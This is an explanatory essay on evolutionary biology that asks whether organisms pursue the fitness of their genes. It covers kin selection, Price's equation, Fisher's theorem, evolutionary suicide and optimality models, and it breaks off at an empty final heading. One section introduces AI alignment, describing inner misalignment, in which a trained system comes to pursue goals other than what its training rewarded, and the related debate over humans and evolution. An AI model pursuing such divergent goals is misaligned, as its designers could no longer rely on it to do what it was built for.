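# Are organisms aligned with the fitness of their genes?

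## What do fitness and alignment mean here?

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use as a template, most often for building a protein, and that parents pass to their offspring. Many genes come in several versions, called alleles, that can occupy the same place in the genome (all of an organism's DNA). Humans, like most animals, carry two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and the two copies may be the same allele or different ones. Differences between alleles account for part of the variation among individuals in size, colour, temperament and resistance to disease. Biologists call that part heritable variation because offspring tend to resemble their parents in it.

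Natural selection happens when heritable variation affects reproduction. Suppose, for simplicity, that 100 organisms reproduce asexually and ten of them carry an allele that makes them harder for predators to see. The carriers leave 1.2 surviving offspring each on average, and the other ninety leave 1.0. The next generation then has 12 carriers among 102 organisms, so their share has risen from 10% to nearly 12%. After fifty generations at the same rates, almost every organism carries the allele. Selection "favours" the allele only in the sense that its carriers reproduce more and its share therefore grows, without anyone choosing it.

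If bad weather halves everyone's average number of offspring, to 0.6 for carriers and 0.5 for the rest, the next generation has 51 organisms. Six of them are carriers, so the carriers' share is again nearly 12%. The population has shrunk by about half, but the allele has spread exactly as fast as before. Selection within a population depends on how well carriers reproduce compared with their neighbours, whether the population grows or shrinks.

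### Fitness, and whose offspring to count

Fitness is the expected number of surviving offspring that an organism leaves, usually compared with others in its population. Health and strength matter only where they raise that number. "Expected" means the average over the different ways that life might go for an organism with the same traits in the same environment. If lightning kills one of two identical twins in childhood and the other goes on to have four children, the twins still had the same fitness. Fitter organisms leave more offspring on average by definition, so the zoologist Ernst Mayr dismissed that prediction as trivial and circular in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). The hard part is finding out which traits raise fitness in which environments.

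If fitness counts only an organism's own offspring, altruism is hard to explain. Biologists call a behaviour altruistic when it lowers an animal's own expected number of offspring and raises another's, whatever the motive (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Biological Altruism*, 2003). A worker honey bee, for example, spends her life gathering pollen to feed her mother's larvae and never has offspring of her own (Rubin, *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, 2024). An allele that contributes to such behaviour should disappear unless the animals that benefit also carry copies of it, as relatives often do.

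The biologist William Hamilton turned this observation into a quantity, inclusive fitness, in 1964. It is the sum of two parts. The first is the number of offspring an organism has, excluding those it owes to help from others. These count in full. The second is the number of extra offspring it causes its relatives to have, each multiplied by a coefficient of relatedness, r. Rubin illustrates the sum with two neighbours. The first has three offspring, one of which exists only because the second helped. In return, the first causes the second to have one extra offspring. The first neighbour's personal fitness is 3. Its inclusive fitness is 2 + (r × 1), which is 2.5 if the two are full sisters (r = 0.5).

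Looser summaries leave out the stripping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Sociobiology* add the whole reproductive output of an individual's kin, weighted by relatedness, "to simplify the mathematics". By this measure, a woman with six nieces has a higher inclusive fitness than a woman with none, even if she did nothing to help them. The shortcut works well enough for a rough comparison, but it gives the wrong answer about how much the aunt's own behaviour helps her genes spread.

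### Hamilton's rule

The same weighting yields a test for when altruism spreads. Selection favours a social behaviour when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring that the actor gives up, b is the number that the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Suppose that a female forgoes one offspring (c = 1) and thereby enables her full sister to raise three more than she otherwise would (b = 3). For full sisters r = 1/2, so rb = 1.5. That exceeds 1, and selection favours the helping. The helper's personal fitness falls by one and her inclusive fitness rises by a half.

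The figure of 1/2 comes from the way that most animals inherit their genes. By Mendel's law of segregation, as Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, state it, an allele has a 50% chance of passing from parent to offspring. Follow a single rare allele in the helper. She had it from one of her parents, and whichever parent it was had an even chance of passing it to her sister as well. Now count copies:

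- The offspring that she gives up would have carried the allele with probability 1/2, so the allele loses 0.5 of a copy.
- Each of the three extra nieces and nephews carries it with probability 1/2 × 1/2, so the allele gains 0.75 of a copy.

The allele gains a net quarter of a copy from each act of help. If the help goes to a half-sister instead, r is 1/4 and rb falls to 0.75, which is less than the cost. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. At those numbers rb equals the cost, because r is 1/2 for a brother and 1/8 for a first cousin.

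*Relatedness and altruism*, an introductory blog post, defines r as a statistical association between the genes of actor and recipient. In effect, r measures how much more likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the actor's alleles. It does not measure raw similarity, so r between strangers is not close to 1 even though any two humans have nearly identical DNA. For average members of the population, r is zero, because helping them raises every allele's numbers in proportion and leaves each allele's share unchanged. Rubin notes that the simple form of the rule makes the extra assumption that the effects of an organism's various interactions add up.

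The gene's-eye view, which Ågren and Clark trace to work of the 1960s and 1970s, treats genes as the "replicators" in evolution and organisms as their "vehicles", because bodies last only a generation while genes are passed down as faithful copies. On this view, the fitness of a gene is the rate at which copies of an allele multiply compared with the alternatives. Most of an animal's alleles have the same even chance of transmission, and what raises the animal's inclusive fitness generally raises theirs. But some stretches of DNA have a better than even chance and spread while harming the body, so their fitness differs from the animal's. Richard Dawkins, who popularised the view in *The Selfish Gene*, allowed himself to write as if genes had conscious aims, provided he could always translate back into respectable language, which here means statements about how fast copies multiply.

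### Two answers to "why?"

A warbler at Mayr's summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August. Mayr listed four causes, which he thought equally legitimate. First, the bird eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. Second, its species has evolved a genetic makeup that makes it respond to seasonal cues, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks this makeup and stays all year. Third, the days had become short enough to make the bird ready to migrate. Fourth, a cold air mass with northerly winds passed over that day.

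Day length and the cold snap are proximate causes, which act on the bird's physiology to produce the behaviour now. Mayr called the winter food shortage and the inherited disposition ultimate causes, because they have a history of many thousands of generations. An ultimate explanation now usually means an account of the reproductive advantage that made a trait spread in the past. Warblers that left when the days shortened outbred those that stayed, and their descendants inherit a response to day length, so they do not need to know anything about winter to migrate.

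Mayr thought that biologists had often argued needlessly because they confused proximate and ultimate causes. Earlier writers had explained the legs of a growing tadpole as an adaptation to life on land. The physiologist Jacques Loeb answered that thyroid gland in the diet makes legs grow even on the youngest tadpole, which could not live on land. Both statements are true, and neither rules out the other. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the study of animal behaviour more finely, into four problems. In Mayr's terms, causation and ontogeny (how a behaviour develops within one lifetime) are proximate, while survival value and evolutionary history are ultimate.

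Words like "want" can describe either why a behaviour evolved or what an animal is aiming at, and the two are easily confused. For example, worker honey bees eat eggs laid by other workers, and a biologist may explain that they want the queen's offspring reared instead. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) accepts this as a metaphor for the ultimate, or evolutionary, explanation. He rejects it as an account of what moves the bee, because her nervous system is too simple and her behaviour too rigid. He thinks her hormones drive it instead. Saying that a bee "wants" something can therefore be good evolutionary biology without telling us anything about the bee's own aims.

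### What a behaviour aims at and what it is for

Even when an animal steers towards a goal, the goal may not be what benefits it. Philosophers still use Larry Wright's 1973 example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water each day. Wright took the goal of this movement to be a roughly constant level of light, which an experimenter can check with artificial lamps. He took its function, meaning the effect for which selection favoured it, to be a constant supply of oxygen, since oxygen levels vary with sunlight.

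Okasha corrects the biology but keeps most of the moral. Light is the main cue, but oxygen is unlikely to be the reason the behaviour evolved. The leading hypothesis is that it keeps plankton away from predators, since many fish hunt by sight and do so best in well-lit water. The likely benefit of responding to light is therefore that fewer plankton are eaten. In a tank without fish, an experimenter could use a lamp to make them swim up and down with no benefit to them.

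Light in this case is a proxy, meaning something that an animal pursues or responds to and that correlated with fitness where the animal evolved. Sweetness is also a proxy, since sweet foods were generally rich in energy.

Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of the goal, but Okasha is more doubtful. Suppose foraging fills an animal's stomach and a full stomach leads to more offspring. If the offspring explain why foraging spread, then the full stomach explains it too, because it led to the offspring. Which of these effects we call "the" function is partly a matter of convention. The plankton may fit this pattern better than Okasha's talk of a correlate suggests, because dim water is part of what hides them. Their goal and its function are still distinct, because a lamp and an empty tank can provide one without the other.

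A goal, in the minimal sense that applies to plankton, is an endpoint that behaviour reaches and returns to after a disturbance. Researchers on animal minds often also require a mental representation of the outcome that helps to produce the action. Okasha describes a test proposed by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for a reward, and the experimenter then uses conditioning to make the reward worthless to the rat. If the rat still presses the lever, it is acting from habit. Behaviour can look planned when it follows a simple rule. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach prey, losing sight of it on the way, but experiments found that they follow a rule of thumb based on horizontal lines in their field of vision. An organism could thus "aim at" fitness in the minimal sense, through behaviour that reliably leads to more offspring, without having any idea of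 offspring.

### Where the word "alignment" comes from

The word "alignment" comes from research on artificial intelligence, where it took hold during the 2010s. An AI system is aligned when its aims or its behaviour match what its designers intend. Developers train modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the system and keeps changes that improve a score. A system that scores well may still come to pursue something other than what the score rewarded, which researchers call inner misalignment.

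Evolution entered the discussion as a precedent because, when the argument took shape, natural selection was the only process known to have produced general intelligence. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between Jacob Cannell and the pseudonymous TekhneMakre (2023), begins from the usual version of the argument, which is that human ancestors evolved under selection for inclusive fitness but people do not try to maximise it, so selecting for a criterion does not by default produce something that pursues that criterion. In this comparison, selection is the designer, fitness is the score, and the brain is the thing designed. In Cannell's more detailed version, the genome specifies the brain's initial structure and learning rules, and the brain then learns over a lifetime, so one optimisation process runs inside another.

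Natural selection differs from a designer in that, as Mayr insisted, it has no purposes. TekhneMakre came to accept this during the dialogue, stopped calling the human case misalignment without qualification, and offered two terms instead. An agent is "values-misaligned" when another agent made it and it tramples its maker's goals. It is "selection-misaligned" when a powerful process selected for one thing and the resulting agent tries to achieve another. Only selection-misalignment can apply to an organism, because an organism has no maker with goals. Asking whether an organism is aligned with the fitness of its genes therefore means comparing what it aims at, or what it does, with the criterion by which its ancestors' alleles spread.

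People disagree about how that comparison comes out for humans. Those who see a failure point to contraception, which people knowingly use to have sex without having children. Soares (2022) argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people regularly trade fitness for other things they value. Those who see a success point to a population of more than eight billion, and Cannell (2023) argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans have done spectacularly well by evolution's own measure. Both sides accept the basic facts. Cannell accepts that many individuals do little to spread their genes, and TekhneMakre, on the other side, accepts that technology has, for now, multiplied human DNA. They disagree about whether to judge by what people try to do or by how many copies of their genes result, and about whether to judge one person or the species.

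## Does natural selection have a goal that an organism could share?

To compare an organism's aims with the criterion of selection, we need an exact statement of the criterion. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published one in 1970. His equation describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

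- z is a parent's value for the trait. It can be any number, such as the size of an animal's antlers, or simply 1 for organisms that carry an allele and 0 for those that don't.
- w is the parent's relative fitness: its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The average of w is therefore always 1.
- Δz is the difference between the parent's value and the average value among its offspring.
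- Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when parents with a high z tend to leave more offspring than the rest. E stands for the average over all parents.

The first term is the effect of selection. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) groups everything else into the second term and calls it transmission.

In the earlier population of 100 organisms, ten carriers of an allele leave 1.2 offspring each and ninety non-carriers leave 1.0. The average is 1.02, so w is 1.176 for carriers and 0.980 for non-carriers. The covariance, which is selection's contribution, is 0.0176. If offspring copy their parents exactly, the second term, for transmission, is zero, and the allele's share rises from 10% to 11.76%. If mutation destroys the allele in one in twenty of the carriers' offspring, the covariance is still 0.0176, but the transmission term is −0.0059, and the share rises only to 11.18%.

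For sexual species, *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* counts successful gametes (sperm or eggs) instead of the offspring counted in the example above. An organism with one copy of an allele has z = 1/2, and if half of its successful gametes carry the allele, transmission doesn't change z. Mutation, chance, or an allele that gets into more than half of the gametes would make the second term nonzero.

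Price also showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.09 and the slope is 0.196, which again gives 0.0176. The formula expresses Darwin's argument that selection needs variation and that the variation has to be correlated with fitness.

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it can't be wrong, and some critics have therefore called it empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's stock answer that his team will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that answer. The equation defines what it means for selection to favour a trait, but it doesn't predict which traits will spread.

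### Why populations do not always become fitter

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the wording of Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, natural selection increases mean fitness at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance for fitness. Additive genetic variance is the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on, because it comes from the separate effects of alleles added together. If W is an organism's number of offspring and g is the heritable part of W, then

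increase in average W = Var(g) / average W

Queller derives this from Price's equation by taking fitness as the trait z, counting only its heritable part, and dropping the transmission term. The covariance of fitness with its heritable part is the variance of that part.

The theorem holds exactly for the 100 organisms. The variance in offspring number, 0.0036, divided by the mean, 1.02, is 0.0035. The mean rises by the same amount in the next generation, from 1.02 to 1.0235, when there are 12 carriers and 90 non-carriers.

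A variance is never negative, so the gain in the theorem is never negative either, but the dropped term can offset it. Selection therefore does not always make populations fitter. Fisher knew that the gain is usually offset and called the cause the "deterioration of the environment", counting the frequencies of the genes themselves as part of the environment. For decades geneticists found cases in which average fitness failed to rise as the theorem seemed to require, even with no mutation and no change in the surroundings, and many concluded that the theorem was wrong. In 1972 Price explained what Fisher had meant. Selection improves a population's fit to the conditions of a moment ago, and the improvement itself may change those conditions.

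Queller uses the sex ratio as an example. When females are in excess, mothers who produce more sons have more grandchildren, so selection favours them. But the extra sons then compete with one another for mates, so the total gain in fitness is smaller than the theorem's figure. Queller admits that it is "a bit of a cheat" to attribute to the environment a change that selection also caused. He defends doing so by comparing selection to generals who always fight the last war, whose methods improve even though the enemy has also learned from that war.

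The theorem's implications for adaptation are still disputed. Okasha concludes in his 2018 book that no theorem justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, and that biologists who expect organisms to be well adapted must defend this with evidence from actual organisms (Wilson's review, *Agents and Goals in Evolution*). Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks this misses the point, because the theorem matters for identifying the quantity that adaptations serve, however imperfectly. These positions are compatible, because a theorem can identify the direction in which selection pushes at each moment without implying that the population ends up any fitter.

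### An allele that spreads until everyone is dead

Selection can even push a population to extinction. Suppose organisms have a single copy of each gene and reproduce asexually, and a share p of them carries an allele that harms everyone, carrier or not, so that a non-carrier leaves 1.5 × (1 − 0.6p) offspring. Carriers leave 5% more, perhaps because they grab shared food and spoil some of it.

| Share of carriers (p) | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Population average |
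| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Close to 100% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Carriers do better than their neighbours at every p, so the allele always spreads. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% per generation, so the allele goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. Once its share passes 59%, the average organism no longer replaces itself. At fixation, when everyone carries the allele, each parent leaves 0.63 offspring, and a population of a million would be gone in about thirty generations.

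The harm drops out of Price's equation because it affects everyone equally, as the bad weather did in the earlier example. Fisher's theorem also holds throughout. At p = 50%, selection raises average fitness by 0.0006 in a generation according to the theorem, but average fitness falls by 0.0106. The difference is deterioration of the environment, all caused by the allele's spread.

The outcome depends on my assumption that the harm grows with the carriers' share of the population, not their number. If the harm came from crowding, it would ease as the population shrank, and the decline might stop short of extinction. The allele would spread in either case.

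Biologists call this kind of outcome evolutionary suicide, or Darwinian extinction. It occurs in many ecological models but has received little attention from empirical workers, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* finds it in simulated soil microbes. They release enzymes that break down organic matter outside their cells, and any microbe nearby can absorb the dissolved food. A mutant that spends a share φ of its resources on enzymes grows at the rate

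(1 − φ)G − m

where m is the death rate and G is the growth that the surrounding food would support in a microbe that made no enzymes. G depends on how much enzyme the whole population has been making, and one mutant barely affects it. So a mutant always does better by spending less. In a large population at a single isolated site, enzyme production wears away until there is too little food to keep the population going. In small populations, chance sometimes lets the enzyme makers win.

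Laboratory evidence comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound, where a small minority become spores and most of the rest die. Some strains, called cheaters, form few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal strains. In repeated experiments cheaters quickly became more common, and in some cases the population then crashed or died out (*Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*). The evidence outside the laboratory is more tentative. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals as traits that selection may favour in individuals even though they raise a species' risk of extinction.

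In a dispute with Cannell in the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, TekhneMakre described two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. A goes to fixation, whether or not the species survives, and B disappears. If selection favoured whatever increased the total number of gene copies, B should have spread instead.

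TekhneMakre added the qualification that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species still has room to grow. The worked case suggests that this concedes too much. The population there has no limit and at first grows by half in every generation, yet the harmful allele still spreads.

Cannell answered that species replicate too. A gene like A may fail in the long run by destroying its species, which creates pressure for defences against such genes. He has a point, since the species alive today are the ones that didn't die out. TekhneMakre replied that the vast majority of selection takes place among the genes within a species. Extinction also comes too late to stop the allele from spreading through the population that it destroys. Selection among species can remove the results of selection within them, but it doesn't change which allele becomes more common from one generation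 to the next. Whether a species' numbers should count as success is a separate question.

### Is fitness the target or only the measure?

Another argument from the alignment debate is that selection has had no constant target. On this view, selection favours particular traits, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them.

Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, and the allele for paleness makes up 60% of the copies of the colour gene. She breeds from all 36 pale moths, three-quarters of the 48 intermediate ones and half of the 16 dark ones. If each chosen moth contributes 100 gametes, each original copy of the pale allele leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark allele leaves 32.5. The pale allele's share rises to 67.5%. The averages of 45 and 32.5 are the alleles' fitnesses, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. She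 was selecting for paleness, and the fitnesses measure how strongly she did so. The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the selecting by eating the more visible moths.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Most peppered moths in England were pale until factory soot darkened the cities. Dark moths then spread because they had become harder for birds to see. After the air cleared, pale moths became common again.

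In some bacteria, selection favours different strains in a repeating cycle, without any outside change. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and spreads. Once every survivor has the antidote, the toxin no longer kills anything and wastes energy, so bacteria that make only the antidote take over. With the toxin gone, the antidote is also a waste, and bacteria that make neither take over. These are unprotected, so a strain that makes both can invade again. By then, selection has favoured both making the toxin and not making it. On this argument, we should expect evolved minds to pursue what selection favoured in their ancestors, such as the care of children, and people mostly do. We shouldn't expect them to pursue fitness, because fitness was never the thing selected.

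The usual reply is that a criterion can stay fixed while the traits that meet it change. Dark moths became common where they survived and reproduced better than pale ones, and pale moths returned when that stopped being true. The breeder's choice of colour determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which moths reproduce, and the colour of the population follows.

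Defenders of the reply compare selection to the training of AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go largely by playing against itself. A tactic that won early in training might lose later, once opponents had learned to defend against it, but the program was rewarded for winning throughout. The counter-argument is that the bacteria are more like a player rewarded for winning in one season and for losing in the next.

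I don't think the counter-argument works. Making the toxin corresponds to a tactic, and no phase of the cycle favours bacteria that leave fewer descendants than their rivals. Price's equation has the same structure, since z can stand for any trait while w always stands for fitness. Gardner's 2020 paper accordingly calls fitness the "target of selection". That label alone can't settle the argument, because w also stands for fitness when a breeder does the choosing. The causal point about the wild moths does settle it. Their success wasn't caused by a preference for a colour, and the only description that covers both the spread of dark moths and the return of pale ones is that each left more descendants at the time.

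The sceptical argument is stronger when applied to minds. Selection can build only from the traits it favours, and if these vary from place to place and century to century, an animal may end up with a collection of separate desires and nothing that corresponds to the criterion behind them. This is a reason to expect the animal's aims to differ from the criterion, but it doesn't show that there was no criterion.

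### Natural selection as an agent

None of this gives natural selection a goal in the ordinary sense. Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agents. The first treats an evolved thing, usually an organism, as if it were pursuing a goal, which he thinks can be good science. The second treats selection itself as the agent, which he thinks biologists should avoid. In Big Biology's interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, he traces the second habit to Darwin, who wrote of natural selection "daily and hourly" scrutinising the world for any advantage. Darwin said this was only a metaphor, but Okasha finds him cavalier, because many early readers did not understand that selection is mechanical and has no foresight.

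Okasha objects to the mistakes that the metaphor encourages. People who picture selection as an agent tend to take the simplest kind of selection as typical. In this kind, the environment stays fixed, a variant's success doesn't depend on how common it is, the best variant replaces the others, and average fitness climbs to a maximum. Okasha says those conditions almost never hold in the real world. They fail for the toxin-making bacteria and for the allele that destroys its own population.

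The philosopher Daniel Dennett often wrote of Mother Nature and defended such language as a tool for prediction. *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) recounts that Dennett answered an earlier critic of agent talk by saying he had expected a parade of embarrassing examples and found none. There is at least one candidate in the history of biology. According to Gardner's account of Price's work, biologists in the first half of the twentieth century commonly explained adaptations as being for the good of the species, and many supposed that selection would favour a trait that harmed its bearer as long as the species benefited. I can't show that talk of Nature as an agent caused this error, but it fits the error well, because someone who imagines Nature looking after her species would expect her to get rid of gene A.

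If selection has no goal, then strictly speaking an organism can't share one with it. TekhneMakre's term "selection-misaligned" allows for this, because it compares the organism's aims with a criterion that nobody has to hold as a goal. But if we name the criterion afterwards, by looking at what evolution produced and declaring that this was what it was searching for, no organism could fail to match it.

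So the criterion has to come from how selection works. An allele spreads when its carriers leave more copies of it than the carriers of rival alleles leave of theirs, and an organism's aims can match this or not. In the doomed population, the aims of a carrier that wanted only a larger share for its allele would match perfectly, while those of a carrier that wanted its species to survive, and held back for the sake of the others, would not.

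## Do organisms behave as if they were maximising their fitness?

An organism can behave in ways that meet the criterion of selection even if it has no aims. Biologists who study behaviour often suppose that an animal acts as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible, and then work out which of its options would best serve that end. This approach, called as-if maximisation, makes no claim about the animal's mind, so it works for plants too. Wilson gives the example of a cactus, which a biologist can treat as an agent that wants to survive and grows spines to keep animals from eating it.

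The claim that organisms behave as if they were maximising their fitness is about individuals, and it can hold even when a population's average fitness falls. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates this claim from claims about average fitness. In the doomed population described earlier, every organism ended up with the better of its two options, even as the population died out.

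### Dung flies and fig wasps

Male yellow dung flies wait around fresh cowpats for females that come to lay eggs. A male's sperm displaces most of what earlier males left, so he fertilises more eggs if he mates for longer, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. In the 1970s the zoologist Geoffrey Parker measured these diminishing returns and found that a male also spends about 156 minutes of each cycle searching for a female and guarding her while she lays. To fertilise the most eggs per hour, a male should leave when another minute of mating would fertilise fewer eggs than he averages per minute over the whole cycle. Based on Parker's measurements, the best mating time is about 41 minutes, and real males mated for about 36 minutes.

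The prediction is off by five minutes, which is small given that a male could in principle have stayed for ten minutes or two hours. We can't tell from the predicted and observed times alone whether the flies fall a little short of the optimum or the model leaves out some disadvantage of mating.

Fig wasps provide a test because a mother's best mix of sons and daughters depends on whether other females lay in the same fig. One or more females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die there. Their young mate inside the fig, and then the daughters fly off to find other figs. A mother alone in a fig needs only enough sons to mate with her daughters, because any further sons would take matings from their brothers. If other mothers have laid there too, her sons can also mate with those mothers' daughters, so more sons are worth having. Hamilton worked out the theory in 1967 and called the effect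 local mate competition.

Suppose that two mothers share a fig and lay 100 eggs each. A mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of matings her sons obtain. If both mothers produce 25 sons, each has 75 daughters and her sons get half of the 150 matings, for a score of 150. If one mother switches to 50 sons while the other stays at 25, she has 50 daughters and her sons get two-thirds of the 125 matings, for a score of about 133. If she switches to 10 sons instead, she scores about 137. No other number of sons gives her a higher score than 25 does.

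The prediction for real wasps is slightly lower, at 21%, because male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, so inbreeding raises a mother's relatedness to her daughters but not to her sons. For n mothers, the predicted share of sons is (n − 1)(2n − 1) / [n(4n − 1)].

| Mothers sharing a fig | Predicted share of sons |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Just enough to mate with the daughters |
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 30% |
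| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 44% |
| Very many | 50% |

In the 1980s, Edward Allen Herre examined broods of three Panamanian wasp species. As the theory predicts, the share of sons rose with the number of mothers, and for a given number of mothers it was lower in the more inbred species. When he later compared more species, the wasps came closest to the best sex ratio in the situations their species met most often. We should expect this if selection shaped the response case by case, and it gives us reason not to expect organisms to respond well to unfamiliar problems.

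These results support as-if maximisation less directly than they seem to. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, point out that biologists usually use maximisation as a working hypothesis to test ideas about a particular behaviour. When a prediction fails, they look for something missing from the model. A direct test of whether animals maximise fitness would need genetic information that hardly anyone has. Still, the working hypothesis could have proved useless. A theory that ignored mating inside the fig would have wrongly predicted that half of every wasp brood would be sons.

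### Grafen's links between genes and design

Even many good predictions wouldn't explain why selection should produce animals that behave as if they were maximising their fitness. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has spent much of his career on this problem. Biologists using optimality models assume that animals are optimal and work out what follows, but Grafen (2008) objected that these models had not satisfactorily justified that assumption. His "formal Darwinism" project tries to justify it by proving links between two kinds of mathematics.

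One side is Price's equation, which describes how gene frequencies change. The other is what economists call an optimisation programme, which consists of a set of options and a maximand. The maximand is a number attached to each option that the agent tries to make as large as possible. Grafen's first maximand was an organism's expected number of offspring relative to the population average.

Imagine a species of bird that can lay three, four or five eggs, and suppose that four yields the most surviving young. Birch sets out four links, which for these birds come to the following:

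- If every bird lays four eggs, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread.
- If every bird lays three, there are again no differences, but a bird that laid four would do better, so the alternative would spread if it appeared.
- If the birds vary, selection can act, and the change in each allele's frequency equals its covariance with fitness.
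- If there are no differences and no available alternative would spread, every bird must be laying four.

The last link runs from genetics to design, which is the direction biologists need. According to this link, when selection can produce no further change, each organism is doing the best it can.

Grafen needed strong assumptions to prove this. He assumed that there is no mutation and that every allele has a fair chance of entering the next generation. He also assumed that all the organisms have the same options with the same payoffs, so the model can't include both a bird in a rich territory and a bird in a poor one. Finally, he assumed that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. *Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) relaxed this last assumption to allow social behaviour, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximised, but the fitness of a behaviour still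 could not depend on how common it was.

Grafen insists in *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014) that fitness maximisation, as biologists use the idea, is different from the rising quantities that mathematicians use to describe systems that change over time. So the links don't depend on a population's average fitness rising as it evolves.

### Why inclusive fitness?

The biologists Stuart West and Andy Gardner argue in *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness* (2013) that inclusive fitness is the quantity organisms should appear designed to maximise. One of their reasons is that an organism can control it. If a bird's sister brings food to the bird's chicks, the bird's total number of surviving offspring depends partly on her sister's behaviour, which she can't choose. Her inclusive fitness leaves out her sister's contribution, so it depends on her own behaviour. Levin and Grafen compare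 total offspring number to being in a group of four. An animal can tend to join groups, but it can't by itself make the group contain four animals.

West and Gardner's other reason is that common ancestry makes relatives equally likely to share a rare allele at almost any place in the genome. Thousands of genes therefore favour the same trade-off between an animal's own offspring and its sister's. If two animals instead shared an allele at just one place, by coincidence or because the allele causes its carriers to seek each other out, their other genes would gain nothing from help between them. A complex adaptation such as an eye or a nest-building instinct needs many genes, and it could hardly evolve if they favoured different trade-offs.

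Inclusive fitness is also easier to measure in the field. A biologist can estimate who helps whom, how many offspring the helper loses and the recipient gains, and how closely the animals are related. To compare total offspring numbers instead, she would have to know which animals carry the allele for helping. The animals she sees helping will usually have fewer offspring than the rest, even when the allele is spreading, because many of the relatives they help also carry it but haven't had occasion to help. Levin and Grafen think this explains why a huge body of field research uses inclusive fitness and almost none uses its rivals.

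### When the best genotype doesn't breed true

The standard counterexample involves malaria. An allele called S produces a variant of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. People with two copies of S have sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of S and one of the usual allele, A, have some resistance to malaria and usually escape the anaemia. People with two copies of A have neither the anaemia nor the resistance. Where malaria is common, the fitnesses might be 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS.

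Let q be the share of S among all copies of the gene, and suppose that people mate at random. A copy of S then has another S as its partner with probability q and an A with probability 1 − q, so its average fitness is

0.2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 − 0.8q

In the same way, the average fitness of a copy of A is

1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 + 0.1q

When S is rare, its copies have a higher average fitness than copies of A, so S spreads. It stops spreading when the two averages are equal, at q = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Both averages are then 0.91, as is the average fitness of the population.

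At that point 79% of people are AA, 20% are AS and 1% are SS. AS is the best genotype, but selection can't raise its share. When both parents are AS, on average a quarter of their children are AA, half are AS and a quarter are SS. If everyone in one generation were AS, average fitness would drop from 1 to 0.775 in the next and then recover only to 0.91.

This population does maximise its average fitness, since no other mixture of the two alleles would give a randomly mating population an average above 0.91. It does so even though four-fifths of its individuals are less fit than they could be, which is the reverse of what happened in the doomed population.

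Birch uses such cases against the claim that Grafen's links justify as-if maximisation. The links are about populations in which selection can have no further effect. At q = 0.11 the population is stable, yet people still differ in fitness, and an allele that protected everyone from malaria without causing anaemia would spread if it existed. In the population where everyone is AS, everyone has the same fitness and no one could do better, yet the population is about to change. So neither stability nor optimality guarantees the other. The links remain true, but biologists study populations they hope are near a stable state, and the links don't imply that the organisms there will be optimal. Grafen raised these examples himself and, as Birch reports, accepted that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links".

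The theorist Peter Hammerstein has replied by comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. It makes temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, but new mutations eventually let it move on, and at the last stop every organism is doing the best it can. The sickle-cell equilibrium would be a temporary stop. This seems right, but it depends on a suitable mutation appearing while malaria is still a threat, which theory can't guarantee. Grafen also can't use this defence, because his proofs assume that there are no mutations.

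### When the best choice depends on everyone else

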